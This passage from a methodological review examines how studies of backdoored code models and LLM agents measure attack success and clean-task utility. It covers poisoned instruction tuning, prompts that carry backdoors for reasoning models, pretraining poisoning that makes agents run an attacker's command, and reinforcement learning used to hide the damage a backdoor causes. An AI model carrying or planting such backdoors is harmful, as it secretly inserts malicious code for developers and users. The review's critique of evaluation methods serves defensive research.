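Li and colleagues found that the function-level ASR closely follows the clean exact match. This is expected, because a model that rarely gets a function right without the trigger won't often get the rest of it right with the trigger. The most extreme example is PLBART on medium-length bug fixes, where it inserted the faulty statement 92.70% of the time but had a function-level ASR of 4.68%.

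If inserting the statement and writing the rest correctly were independent, multiplying the first two columns would predict the third. For Java to C#, the product is about 64%, but the measured rate was 55.20%. The measured rate is below the product on all five tasks, so the trigger probably makes the model slightly less likely to write the rest of the function correctly.

A stronger model could therefore have a higher function-level ASR even if its backdoor activated no more often, so comparing these rates between models can end up comparing how good the models are. The statement-level rate is better for comparing backdoors, though Li and colleagues note that it also depends somewhat on the model's ability, because the model has to write the planted statement correctly.

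Exact match is also a much stricter test than running the program. A function with a renamed variable works just as well but doesn't match the reference, so the 3.57% for medium-length bug fixes almost certainly understates how often the model produced a usable function with the faulty statement in it.

### MalInstructCoder

Hossen and colleagues evaluated generated programs by running them instead of comparing their text. Their framework, MalInstructCoder, poisons the examples used to train a model to follow coding instructions. For the backdoor attack, they poisoned 81 examples, or 0.5% of the training data. They then generated 10 programs for each HumanEval problem, with and without the trigger. All figures in the table are percentages.

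| Model | pass@1, benign | pass@1, backdoored, no trigger | pass@1, backdoored, trigger | ASR@1, no trigger | ASR@1, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 41.5 | 40.3 | 40.5 | 0.8 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 58.6 | 59.5 | 56.6 | 0.7 | 81.7 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 44.1 | 45.2 | 40.3 | 0.5 | 76.9 |

None of the three backdoored models in Hossen and colleagues' study lost more than 1.2 points on clean inputs, where StarCoder2 scored 45.2. They describe StarCoder2's fall from 44.1 to 40.3 as the largest drop in performance, but the 40.3 comes from triggered inputs, so it doesn't measure clean-task utility. The pass rate on triggered inputs is also useful because it shows whether the malicious programs still solve the developer's problem.

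For safety, Hossen and colleagues commented out the malicious code before running the tests. They could find it easily because they had marked it in the training examples and the models reproduced the markers. The tests therefore measure the program without the malicious code, and can't show whether that code would have broken the program or changed its output.

This procedure worked less well when the malicious code was mixed into the program instead of placed at the end. In one version of this attack, CodeLlama's pass@1 was 32.9%. Hossen and colleagues attribute these low pass rates to their procedure, which can make a program fail its tests if the model doesn't embed the malicious code in the expected way. A reader could easily mistake the low pass rates for damage done by the backdoor.

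Even in the simpler version, the 76.9% to 86.3% ASR is higher than the rate at which developers would get working programs that contain malicious code. With the trigger, 40.5% of CodeLlama's programs passed and 86.3% contained malicious code, so between 26.8% and 40.5% did both. For StarCoder2, the share that did both is between 17.2% and 40.3%.

Hossen and colleagues measured attack success by having GPT-3.5 label each program malicious or normal. They told it to count programs that execute arbitrary system commands as malicious, among other things. This rule is reasonable for HumanEval, whose problems seldom need system commands. It is riskier for their second attack, which is triggered by ordinary requests about managing an operating system. A good answer to such a request may need a system command, and GPT-3.5 could label it malicious. The comparison rate of about 1% for that attack comes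 from HumanEval problems, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3.5 makes this mistake.

Hossen and colleagues also explicitly asked three benign models to add malicious code, to estimate the highest rate an attacker might achieve. The models complied 56.9% to 81.2% of the time, and each backdoored model exceeded its benign counterpart's rate. A benign model's compliance rate is therefore not an upper limit on a backdoor's success rate, though it helps show whether the model can write the target output.

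### AKRASIA and reasoning models

In *AKRASIA*, Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The attacker gets access to the user's prompt, for example through a dishonest prompt-improvement service, and adds instructions and examples that contain the backdoor. The attack doesn't involve training. The average ASR of up to 99.34% reported in the abstract comes from multiple-choice questions about code. For code generation, the highest average was 90.4%.

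The code generation evaluation used 175 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks with tests. The table gives averages over several trigger types.

| Model | Accuracy, trigger | Accuracy, no trigger | ASR | Target output without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.852 | 0.954 | 0.617 | 0.073 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.808 | 0.946 | 0.552 | 0.345 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.930 | 0.927 | 0.904 | 0.052 |
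| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.803 | 0.113 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.880 | 0.860 | 0.897 | 0.206 |

Chua and colleagues conclude that the attack has little or no effect on accuracy, which is fair for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. But Claude's accuracy was about 10 points lower with the trigger than without it, and GPT-5.5's was about 14 points lower, even though the planted code was designed not to affect whether a program is correct.

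If the pass rate and the attack success rate come from the same programs, Gemini's rates are both high enough that at least 83.4% of its programs must have worked and contained the attacker's code. For GPT-5.5, that share could be anywhere from 36.0% to 55.2%.

The last column is the false trigger rate, the share of programs that include the attacker's code when the trigger is absent. It was 34.5% for GPT-5.5, so the trigger raised the share by only about 21 points. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the attacker's code, because the model still solved 94.6% of the problems.

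Chua and colleagues also use an unusual "clean" condition, the attacker's full prompt without the trigger, so the model still receives the added instructions and examples. This is the right condition for measuring the false trigger rate and the clean-task utility of the backdoored prompt. But the table has no results for the user's original prompt, so we can't tell from the 94.6% whether the attacker's additions made GPT-5.5 better or worse at its ordinary work.

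## Which benign baseline to use, and why an attack can score above it

To isolate the backdoor's effect on GPT-5.5, Chua and colleagues would have needed to test a prompt with similar added instructions and examples but no backdoor. Even a result for the user's original prompt would not have been enough, because such additions can change a model's score with or without a backdoor.

In most backdoor studies, the backdoored model differs from the benign one in several ways, and the choice of baseline determines which of these differences affect the gap in clean scores.

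| Benign baseline | What else differs, apart from the backdoor | What the gap in clean scores measures |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model, before any of the attacker's training | All the ordinary training the attacker added | What a user gains or loses by switching to the attacker's version |
| Model trained on the same data without the poison | Nothing, if the amount of training is equal | The effect of the poison |
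| Generic benign instruction | The wording, and the effort that went into it | What a user gains or loses compared with a plain instruction |
| Benign instruction optimised as hard as the attack | Nothing, if the search is equal | The effect of the backdoor |

The untouched model and the generic instruction are reasonable baselines for someone deciding which version to use, because that person doesn't care whether the poison or ordinary training improved the model. But a researcher testing whether a backdoor damages a model needs a matched baseline, with the same data, training and optimisation effort. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) follows this principle by measuring the ASR and clean accuracy of each backdoored neural network and its clean counterpart under identical conditions.

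A tester can remove the poison from the benign model's training data in two ways. Deleting the poisoned examples leaves the benign model with fewer examples to train on, which was a problem in Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's comparison at a poisoning rate of 10%. If the tester instead replaces each poisoned example with its clean version, both models train on the same number of examples.

### ARIA's clean scores

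The ARIA study uses a generic benign instruction as its baseline. The table gives the average clean score across the four models for this instruction and for each attack.

| Task and measure | Benign | Word-based attack | BadChain | DarkMind | ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection, accuracy | 0.463 | 0.435 | 0.546 | 0.509 | 0.576 |
| Comment generation, quality score | 0.229 | 0.216 | 0.183 | 0.208 | 0.267 |
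| Code generation, cross-site scripting, pass@1 | 0.688 | 0.708 | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.715 |
| Code generation, SQL injection, pass@1 | 0.695 | 0.665 | 0.610 | 0.497 | 0.677 |

ARIA scored 11.3 points above the benign instruction on detection and 2.7 points above it on the cross-site scripting tasks, but 1.8 points below it on the SQL injection tasks. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that ARIA has the best clean-task utility across all tasks, which is true among the four attacks but not when the benign instruction is included.

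They attribute the gains to ARIA's search, which takes clean-task performance into account and so produces "more carefully crafted instructions than a generic benign baseline". This is plausible, but it also means that less effort went into the baseline instruction than into ARIA's.

The search measured clean performance on 20 validation items from SALLM. A candidate only had to match a clean instruction's score on those items, so it got no credit for a higher one. This rule is therefore a better explanation for why ARIA's clean scores seldom fell far below the baseline than for an 11-point lead over it.

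### What the ablation supports

The ablation, in which Chen and colleagues removed parts of ARIA's search on Mistral-Large, leads to different conclusions for detection and code generation.

| Task | Benign instruction | ARIA without clean feedback | ARIA without triggered feedback | Full ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.482 | 0.482 |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.650 | 0.520 | 0.600 | 0.620 |
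| SQL injection | 0.670 | 0.530 | 0.580 | 0.600 |

The clean feedback seems to help, since removing it lowered the score on all three tasks and reduced comment quality from 0.253 to 0.203. On detection, it accounts for nearly all of ARIA's lead over the benign instruction, because the version without it scored about the same as the baseline.

On code generation, though, full ARIA scored below the benign instruction on this model. Without clean feedback, the backdoored instruction scored 13 points lower than the benign one on cross-site scripting and 14 points lower on SQL injection. Adding the feedback recovered 10 of the 13 points and 7 of the 14.

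These two results also fail ARIA's own acceptance rule. Their clean scores are below the benign instruction's, and their ASRs of 0.600 and 0.300 are below the required minimum of 0.8. Either the search used up its 20 rounds without finding an acceptable candidate, or it found one that did well on the validation items but worse on the test items, and the final scores are consistent with both explanations.

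The version without triggered feedback is the study's closest equivalent to an optimised benign instruction. Its backdoor almost never worked on detection and SQL injection, although it went through the same clean-task search. Its clean-task score matched full ARIA's on detection and was 2 points lower on SQL injection. This is weak evidence that the working backdoor did not reduce clean performance and that the gain on detection came from the search. The version is only a rough substitute for an optimised benign instruction, because its search still used GPT-4o to write a backdoored instruction and each version comes from a single search.

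Another experiment by Chen and colleagues makes their explanation less certain. They varied the maximum number of rounds on GPT-5.4 and found that the ASR rose with more rounds while the clean scores stayed stable. If feedback had been gradually improving the clean scores, those scores should have risen too. Perhaps the improvement came in the first few rounds, after which the candidates met the minimum and the search no longer needed to improve them. Or GPT-4o's first draft may already have been better than the generic instruction.

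### Attacks that gained without feedback

BadChain and DarkMind also score above the benign instruction on detection, though neither had clean-task feedback. BadChain's gain of 8.3 points is nearly three-quarters of ARIA's. So feedback can't fully explain the detection gains, unless the three attacks happened to gain for different reasons.

The benign instruction may have been weak. Under that instruction, Mistral-Large warned about almost all of the vulnerable code but usually named the wrong type of vulnerability, so stating the expected answer more clearly could have raised the score a lot. If so, any reasonably detailed instruction might have beaten the baseline, with or without a backdoor.

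The attacks may also have helped the model reason. BadChain gives it worked examples with written-out reasoning and adds a malicious step to some of them. DarkMind also acts through the model's intermediate reasoning steps. Working through a function before naming the flaw could easily help with detection, but might help less with writing a short comment or a program. The results fit this fairly well, since both attacks scored below the benign instruction on the other three tests. Zhang and colleagues' word-based attack, which adds a rule about a trigger word but no reasoning, scored below the baseline on detection.

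The attacks' higher averages could be due to chance. If 27 items were left for the detection test, ARIA's lead is about three more correct answers per model, BadChain's about two and DarkMind's about one. All four models also answered the same items, so a few items that happened to suit the attacks' instructions could have raised several averages at once.

A tester could check the effect of reasoning by giving the benign model BadChain's worked examples without the malicious steps. If accuracy rose from 0.463 to around 0.55, the examples would explain the gain. If accuracy stayed the same, a weak baseline or chance would become a more likely explanation.

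The tester could check for a weak baseline by having several people or models write benign instructions and reporting the range of scores, which could be wide. Chen and colleagues changed the model that writes ARIA's instructions while keeping the target model and task the same. GPT-5.4's detection accuracy was 0.259 with Llama-3.1-8B as the writer, 0.482 with Mistral-Large and 0.598 with GPT-4o. When scores vary this much between writers, the score from one benign instruction is a poor estimate of how well the model does without a backdoor.

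### The missing baseline

A two-by-two design separates the effect of the backdoor from the effect of optimisation. The tester writes a plain benign instruction and a plain backdoored one, then produces an optimised one of each kind. The scores below are invented.

| | No backdoor | Backdoor | Cost of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not optimised** | 0.46 | 0.44 | 2.0 points |
| **Optimised** | 0.60 | 0.576 | 2.4 points |
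| **Gain from optimisation** | 14.0 points | 13.6 points | |

Comparing only the optimised backdoored instruction with the plain benign one would show a gain of 11.6 points. Comparing the two optimised instructions shows that the backdoor lowers the score by 2.4 points. The first comparison hides this loss because it includes the gain from optimisation, which would have helped a benign instruction just as much.

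The plain backdoored instruction is useful too, because how much a backdoor lowers the score can depend on optimisation. If this instruction had scored 0.30, the backdoor would have lowered the score by 16 points before optimisation and 2.4 after, which would mean that the search had compensated for most of the damage. ARIA's code generation results on Mistral-Large look somewhat like this.

Three of the invented scores resemble the real detection averages for the benign instruction, the word-based attack (which involved no search) and ARIA. The 0.60 has no real counterpart because the study has no optimised benign instruction. If such an instruction scored 0.50, ARIA would have a real advantage to explain, whereas a score of 0.65 would mean that ARIA's backdoor substantially lowers its detection score.

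To match the attack's search, the benign search should use GPT-4o to write the candidates, with the same validation items, feedback on clean results, number of rounds and rule for choosing the final candidate. The number of rounds has to be fixed because ARIA stops as soon as a candidate meets all its criteria. A benign search that only had to match a clean instruction might stop after the first attempt, with little or no optimisation.

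Running a set of benign searches would be fairly cheap. The 16 main ARIA searches, one for each model and test, cost about $114 in total, and the four detection searches cost about $12. Benign searches would probably cost no more, since they don't need to run the triggered samples.

### Selection on validation items

A search can also make an instruction look better than it is by selecting it for a lucky validation score. Suppose a candidate's true accuracy is 0.50, meaning that it would get half of a very large set of items right. The attacker tries it on 20 validation items and keeps it only if it gets at least 10 right. It passes about 59% of the time, and when it does, it averages 11.5 correct answers, or 0.575, because the rule discards every score below 10.

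On separate test items, the candidate's average goes back to 0.50. The extra 7.5 points came from the choice of candidate, not from any improvement at the task.

A worse candidate can pass in the same way. A candidate with a true accuracy of 0.40 has about a 24% chance of getting at least 10 of the 20 items right. If a search tried 20 such candidates with independent results, the chance of at least one passing would be above 99%. The true chance would be lower because real candidates resemble each other and are tested on the same items. Still, a long enough search can easily find an instruction that matches the benign score on the validation items but is 10 points worse in use.

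Chen and colleagues repeated each test five times during the search. At temperature 0, the model mostly gives the same answers to the same 20 items each time, so the repeats remove little of this kind of luck. Adding validation items would help much more.

Selection probably didn't cause ARIA's gain in detection. Judging by the scores, the test appears to have excluded the 20 validation items, and a lucky choice on those 20 would not raise accuracy on the other 27. This is less clear for comments and code generation, where the validation and test items also come from SALLM and Chen and colleagues don't state whether they overlap. Any shared items would favour ARIA over a benign instruction that wasn't chosen for its results.

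The remedy is to keep the final test items out of every decision about the attack, including when to stop the search and which version to publish. Scoring the optimised benign instruction on the same items would then give a fair comparison.

### Extra training

When a model with a backdoor in its weights outscores an untouched baseline, the usual reason is extra training. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the TrojanPuzzle attack to poison CodeGen 6B, a code model with 6 billion parameters. The poisoned model scored slightly higher than the original on HumanEval. They suggest that the attack did little harm because it is so narrowly targeted. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the score improved.

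The same study includes benign versions of CodeGen 6B with extra training on secure Python code. One used LoRA, a training method that takes less computing power because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. All figures are percentages.

| CodeGen 6B | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 25.98 | 38.61 | 63.10 |
| Poisoned | 26.01 | 38.89 | 63.63 |
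| Benign extra training with LoRA | 26.29 | 38.97 | 63.66 |

The benign LoRA version gained more than the poisoned one at every k, as did three of the six other training methods in the study. Training without poison can therefore produce gains of this size, although the benign versions aren't a matched baseline because they trained on different data.

The gains may be too small to need an explanation. A rise of 0.03 points in pass@1 equals about a twentieth of one of HumanEval's 164 problems. The seven benign methods had pass@1 scores from 23.51 to 28.82, so the choice of training method mattered far more than the poisoning did.

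Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used a much better baseline. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, some without poison and some with a poisoning rate of at most 0.1%. They then gave every model the same clean training to become an agent that operates a computer by writing commands. In three stages, the models imitated good examples, learned which of two answers people preferred, and practised tasks that a program could check. The poisoned and unpoisoned models therefore both received any benefit from this training.

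| Clean test of the 4-billion-parameter models | Unpoisoned | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks, after training on web text | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| First token of the command correct, finished agent | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Whole command matches the reference, finished agent | 11.9% | 11.5% |

With one type of trigger, the strongest of these backdoored agents ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. Hu and colleagues conclude that the poison does not reduce capability. The three comparisons support that, because two small gains and one small loss are roughly what one would expect if the poison had no effect.

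The 2.6-point gain on the first token is the only difference large enough to call for an explanation. Hu and colleagues trained each poisoned model three times with different random seeds, the numbers that control the random parts of training, but trained the unpoisoned models only once. If that single run scored slightly lower than usual, the poisoned models would look better by comparison. Two more unpoisoned runs would have helped settle this, though training a model from scratch takes a lot of compute.

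The poison documents could also have made the model slightly better at choosing commands, because they gave it more text about running servers, networks and databases. They were synthetic manuals, change logs and similar documents, and at a poisoning rate of 0.1% they came to about 100 million tokens. Training the unpoisoned model on the same documents, without the sentences that connect the trigger to the attacker's command, would remove this difference. Any benefit was probably small because so little of the data was poison, and the lower score on whole commands gives no sign of one.

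### When the attacker repairs the model

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that first damages clean performance and then restores some of it. They fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 coding agents, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 9 billion, on coding tasks solved by a larger model, some of them poisoned. They then used reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 coding tasks, rewarding the agent when it solved one.

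The baseline was the model with neither stage applied. TerminalBench-Lite contains tasks in a command-line environment, and SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from GitHub projects. The clean scores below are average rewards, and all figures are percentages.

| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untouched | 31.0 | 42.9 | not applicable |
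| 4B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8 |
| 4B, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2 |
| 9B, untouched | 40.9 | 54.3 | not applicable |
| 9B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1 |
| 9B, after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8 |

Fine-tuning lowered each model's score by between 4.8 and 6.9 points on each benchmark. Syros and colleagues write that any loss "can be attributed to the attack" because they measured performance before and after poisoning. That is true of the attack as a whole, but the poison itself may have contributed little to the loss. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning coding models of similar size on clean data lowered scores by about five points, so a model with the same fine-tuning and no poison might have lost nearly as much.

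The 4B model's final score on TerminalBench-Lite is 4.6 points above the untouched baseline, probably also because of ordinary training. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to solve coding tasks using Terminus 2, the same agent software that Syros and colleagues used for the benchmarks. They did not give the untouched model this training. A benign model given both stages of training could well have gained as much or more.

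Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers "most or all" of the lost performance. For the 4B model, this is a fair description of the TerminalBench-Lite results but slightly overstates those on SWE-bench Verified, where the model recovered 2.8 of the 4.8 points it lost. For the 9B model, the conclusion is wrong on these averages. After 22 steps, the model had recovered 0.7 of the 5.1 points it lost on TerminalBench-Lite and none of the 6.9 it lost on SWE-bench Verified.

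The claim about the 9B model depends on excluding tasks on which the agent ran out of time. Without those tasks, its TerminalBench-Lite score is 57.8, compared with 51.3 for the untouched model. This helps explain the loss, because fine-tuning seems to have made the agents work longer on each task. But each model times out on different tasks, so the two scores cover different sets of tasks. If a model tends to time out on hard tasks, excluding them inflates its score. It also ignores delays that matter to a developer waiting for an answer.

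The untouched baseline does suit another of their arguments, that a victim might choose the backdoored model because it performs better. A developer comparing the attacker's 4B model with the official one on TerminalBench-Lite would prefer the attacker's. In the other three comparisons of a finished model with its untouched version, the developer would prefer the untouched version. The developer might also compare the attacker's model with benign fine-tuned versions from other people, and nothing here shows that the attacker's would perform better than those.

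Measuring the effect of the poison itself would require a model that went through both stages of training on clean data. Syros and colleagues already have much of this data, because they made a clean counterpart of each poisoned example, with the same context but no trigger or malicious action, to teach the model when not to activate. They could fine-tune a benign model on the clean tasks and these counterparts for the same total number of steps as the poisoned model, then give it the same reinforcement learning.

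### A shift in the answers

Even with equal training and optimisation, a backdoored model can score higher than its baseline because it gives some answers more often. The vulnerability detector that predicted "safe" more often had higher accuracy because most of the code was safe, but its recall halved. A matched baseline alone would not reveal this, because the difference in overall accuracy would still look like an improvement.

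Comparing results for each type of item, as well as overall, can reveal losses that the overall score hides. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) gives examples from image classifiers that had gone through a procedure to remove a backdoor. After one attack and repair, overall accuracy changed by only 0.01 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 1.47 points. After another attack and the same repair method, overall accuracy fell by 2.05 points and accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 13.80. A vulnerability detector could similarly lose much of its ability to find one type of flaw, which would help an attacker interested in that type.

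For a detector, the tester should compare how often the benign and backdoored versions give each answer, and how often each answer is right. For code generation, the tester should check which tasks each version solves. Two models that both pass 60 of 100 tasks might have all 60 in common, or only 20, and in the second case the backdoor or the extra training has changed the model a great deal.

### Chance

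Some gains over the clean model are too small to mean anything. In *IU* (2026), a study of backdoors in image classifiers, the clean model had an accuracy of 69.71%. At the lowest poisoning rate, the backdoored models averaged 69.72%, but the standard deviation across trigger-visibility settings was 0.30 points, thirty times the gain. At the two higher poisoning rates, the averages were 69.66% and 69.70%, just below the clean model.

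The spread in that study comes from changing the trigger, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would vary if the researchers trained the same model again. The clean model has only a single figure. A tester should train both versions with several random seeds to estimate the effect of chance. For an instruction backdoor, the tester should repeat the whole search, not just the test of one finished instruction. The benign version needs as many repeats as the backdoored one, because a baseline that scores low by chance can make an attack look successful.

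## How large a difference the test data can show

Training a model several times shows how much its score changes from run to run. The score also depends on which test items the tester used, which outputs the model happened to produce and, if the attacker poisoned training data, which examples the attacker altered. Repeating one step, such as training the model or sampling its outputs, measures only some of this variation.

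| What the tester repeats | What the spread of results measures |
|---|---|
| The same model on the same items at temperature 0 | Almost nothing, except small irregularities in how the model runs |
| The same model on the same items at its normal temperature | Chance in the outputs |
| The same model on new items | Chance in the choice of items, and in the outputs |
| Training with a new seed and the same poisoned examples | Chance in training |
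| Training with a new seed and newly chosen poisoned examples | Chance in training and in the choice of examples, combined |

Testers rarely have a second set of items, but they can use the variation in results across the items they have to estimate how much the choice of items affects the overall result.

### Test items and repeated outputs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variance of a score into two parts. For n items and K outputs per item,

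variance of the score = (variance between items + average variance within items ÷ K) ÷ n

The variance in a measured success rate comes partly from some items being harder than others and partly from luck in the individual outputs. Suppose the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 on the hardest item to 1 on the easiest. The variance between items is then 1/12, and the average variance within items is 1/6. Generating two outputs per item instead of one lowers the total variance by a third, and generating four lowers it by half. Extra outputs can never lower it by more than two-thirds because they reduce only the variance within items, whereas adding items reduces both parts.

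A tester who generates five outputs for each of 27 items should average the five results for each item and calculate the uncertainty from the 27 averages, because the 135 results aren't independent.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the variance within items but can increase the variance between them. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, the model then always gets an item right if its chance of success was above one half, and otherwise always gets it wrong. This triples the variance between items to 1/4, which equals the total variance with one random output per item, and repeating the test can no longer reduce that total. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

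When Chen and colleagues varied the temperature on GPT-5.4, ARIA's detection accuracy stayed between 0.593 and 0.630, a range of 3.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that randomness in the outputs has little effect on accuracy for this model. However, the test items were presumably the same each time, so the result does not show how much accuracy would change with different items.

### An interval for one score

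ARIA's largest reported gain over the benign instruction in any single detection result is on Mistral-Large, where accuracy rose from 0.296 to 0.482. These scores fit 8 and 13 correct answers out of 27 test items. The total of 27 is inferred because Chen and colleagues don't state it, and a few of their other scores don't fit it.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in 95% of repeated tests. Here, the true value is the model's accuracy over a very large set of similar items. For a proportion p from n items, the Wilson interval is

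(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The range is 0.16 to 0.48 for the benign instruction and 0.31 to 0.66 for ARIA's. With so few items, the test barely distinguishes a poor detector from one that is right almost half the time.

Miller recommends a simpler interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this method for thousands of items but not for fewer than a few hundred. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 items and a known true accuracy. At 100 items, the 95% intervals included the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead.

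A shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is tolerable, but the simple interval is useless when every result is the same. ARIA's ASR for detection on GPT-5.4 was 1.000, so the simple method gives an interval from 1.000 to 1.000, as if no triggered input could ever fail. If the test had 27 triggered inputs, the Wilson interval would be 0.88 to 1.00.

### Comparing two models on the same items

The two intervals for Mistral-Large overlap, but that doesn't show that the two scores are equal. The intervals also don't account for both instructions being tested on the same items. An item that is hard under one instruction is probably hard under the other, so comparing the results item by item removes some of the noise.

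Miller recommends this paired comparison. In his example, two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. He says pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third, but his formula gives a half.

McNemar's test compares paired right-or-wrong answers. It excludes the items on which both instructions succeeded or both failed, and counts the rest as gains or losses for the attack. If the two instructions were equally good, each remaining item would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction.

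ARIA's net gain on Mistral-Large is five items. In the most favourable case, it gained five and lost none, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If it lost any items and gained more to offset them, the evidence is weaker.

| Items gained | Items lost | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.227 |
| 13 | 8 | 0.383 |

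In the last row, ARIA's instruction fails on all 8 items that the benign instruction gets right. Chen and colleagues don't report results for each item, so we can't tell which case is correct, but none is significant at the 0.05 level. With 27 items, the smallest improvement that could be significant is six gains and no losses, or 22 percentage points.

There is somewhat better evidence that ARIA's instruction made Mistral-Large miss more flaws. With that instruction, the model's rate of wrong "safe" answers on clean inputs was 0.259, which fits 7 of 27 items, compared with at most one item for the benign instruction. The p-value is between 0.016 and 0.070, depending on which items these were. Both calculations test a result chosen after seeing the data, so even a p-value of 0.016 is weak evidence on its own.

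### Four models are not four samples of items

Combining the four models gives 108 answers per instruction instead of 27, so ARIA's average lead of 11.3 points is about 12 more correct answers. The p-value would be about 0.0005, but only if those were 12 independent gains with no losses.

But all four models answered the same items. If three items happened to suit ARIA's instructions and all four models gained those three, the combined count would still be 12, but there would be only three independent events. The p-value for three gains and no losses is 0.25. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much the models' gains overlap.

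Miller describes the same problem in tests that ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into many languages. The standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves a score, and he recommends a clustered version that allows for related results within each group. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one in a test with 250 groups of translated maths questions, and 3.05 times in a reading test.

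This correction needs many groups, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were also unreliable on small datasets. A simpler approach for ARIA's test would be to average each item's gain or loss across the four models and analyse those 27 averages, treating the items as the sample. This would still not show how the attack works on other models, because the test sampled only four.

### What zero false triggers can rule out

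ARIA's measured false trigger rate was zero in most settings. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no false triggers in 27 independent clean inputs is (1 − r)²⁷, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.105. Zero out of 27 is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 10.5%, using a one-sided 95% bound.

A developer who used such a model on 100 functions a day could get around ten false triggers. To bring the bound below 1%, a tester would need 299 clean inputs with no false triggers. Dividing 3 by the number of inputs approximates the bound, giving 11% for 27 inputs and 1% for 300.

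A non-zero rate is just as uncertain in a small test. The Wilson interval for the 7 wrong "safe" answers out of 27 on Mistral-Large is 0.13 to 0.45. Rerunning the same inputs at temperature 0 would not narrow this interval or the bound for a zero rate.

### Training runs and the choice of poisoned examples

The results of attacks that poison training data can vary far more between runs than the number of test items would suggest. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* tests a method, TNCS, that chooses which training examples to poison by estimating how much the trigger itself pushes a model towards the target output. The paper measures some of the variation between runs by repeating random selection, one of the methods in its comparison, five times per setting and the other methods three times.

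In one code repair test with 0.20% of the training data poisoned, random selection had an average ASR of 57.76%, with a standard deviation of 30.19 points across five runs. The researchers measured ASR on 15% of the test set, or about 875 functions, so the standard error due to the choice of test items is only about 1.7 points, compared with 13.5 points due to variation between runs. A tester who trained one model and calculated a confidence interval from the test items alone would be far too confident about how well the attack works.

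An average can also be far from the result of every run. In a clone detection test, where the model judges whether two functions do the same thing, one earlier selection method had an average ASR of 37.22% with a standard deviation of 52.68 points. Three runs with rates of about 98%, 7% and 7% would produce these figures. The benign model's rate was about 8%, so the attack probably worked once and failed twice. In cases like this, the individual results are more useful than the average.

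Random selection draws new poisoned examples for each run, so the spread in its results reflects both the choice of examples and the randomness of training. To separate the two, a tester could draw several sets of poisoned examples and train several models on each set. Differences between models trained on the same set would come from training, and any additional differences between sets would come from the examples.

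The standard deviations are uncertain too, because each comes from only three runs. The researchers report that TNCS reduced the spread between runs by up to six times, based on a code repair setting where the standard deviation fell from 27.33 points with random selection to 4.46 with TNCS. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the 4.46 is roughly 2 to 28, which includes the figure for random selection. TNCS may well be more consistent, since it had the smaller spread in most of the code repair settings at this poisoning rate, but this data can't support a figure as precise as sixfold.

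The study runs the trigger-only control for its classification tasks. It counts an attack as showing clear evidence of a backdoor only if the attack's average ASR exceeds the benign model's by more than the benign model's standard deviation. This precaution is sensible but not strict, because it ignores how much ASR varies among the poisoned models. In one defect detection setting, random selection met this criterion with an ASR of 58.26%, compared with 55.83% for the benign model. The standard error of the poisoned average was about 4.2 points, so the 2.4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

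### "No significant difference" does not mean preserved

Researchers usually want to show that a backdoored model performs about as well as the benign one. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because it assumes that the two perform equally and measures the evidence against that assumption. If the test set is too small, the result will seldom be significant, even when the backdoor has made the model worse.

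Suppose a backdoor makes a model fail 15% of all test items that it used to get right and pass 5% of all test items that it used to get wrong, so its accuracy falls by 10 percentage points. With 27 items, McNemar's test would find this loss significant only about 8% of the time. The rest of the time, testers would report no significant difference, and some would conclude that the attack preserved utility.

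A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the backdoored model is worse by at least a certain margin, and requires evidence against it.

1. Before seeing any results, the tester chooses the largest loss that would be too small to matter, such as 3 percentage points.
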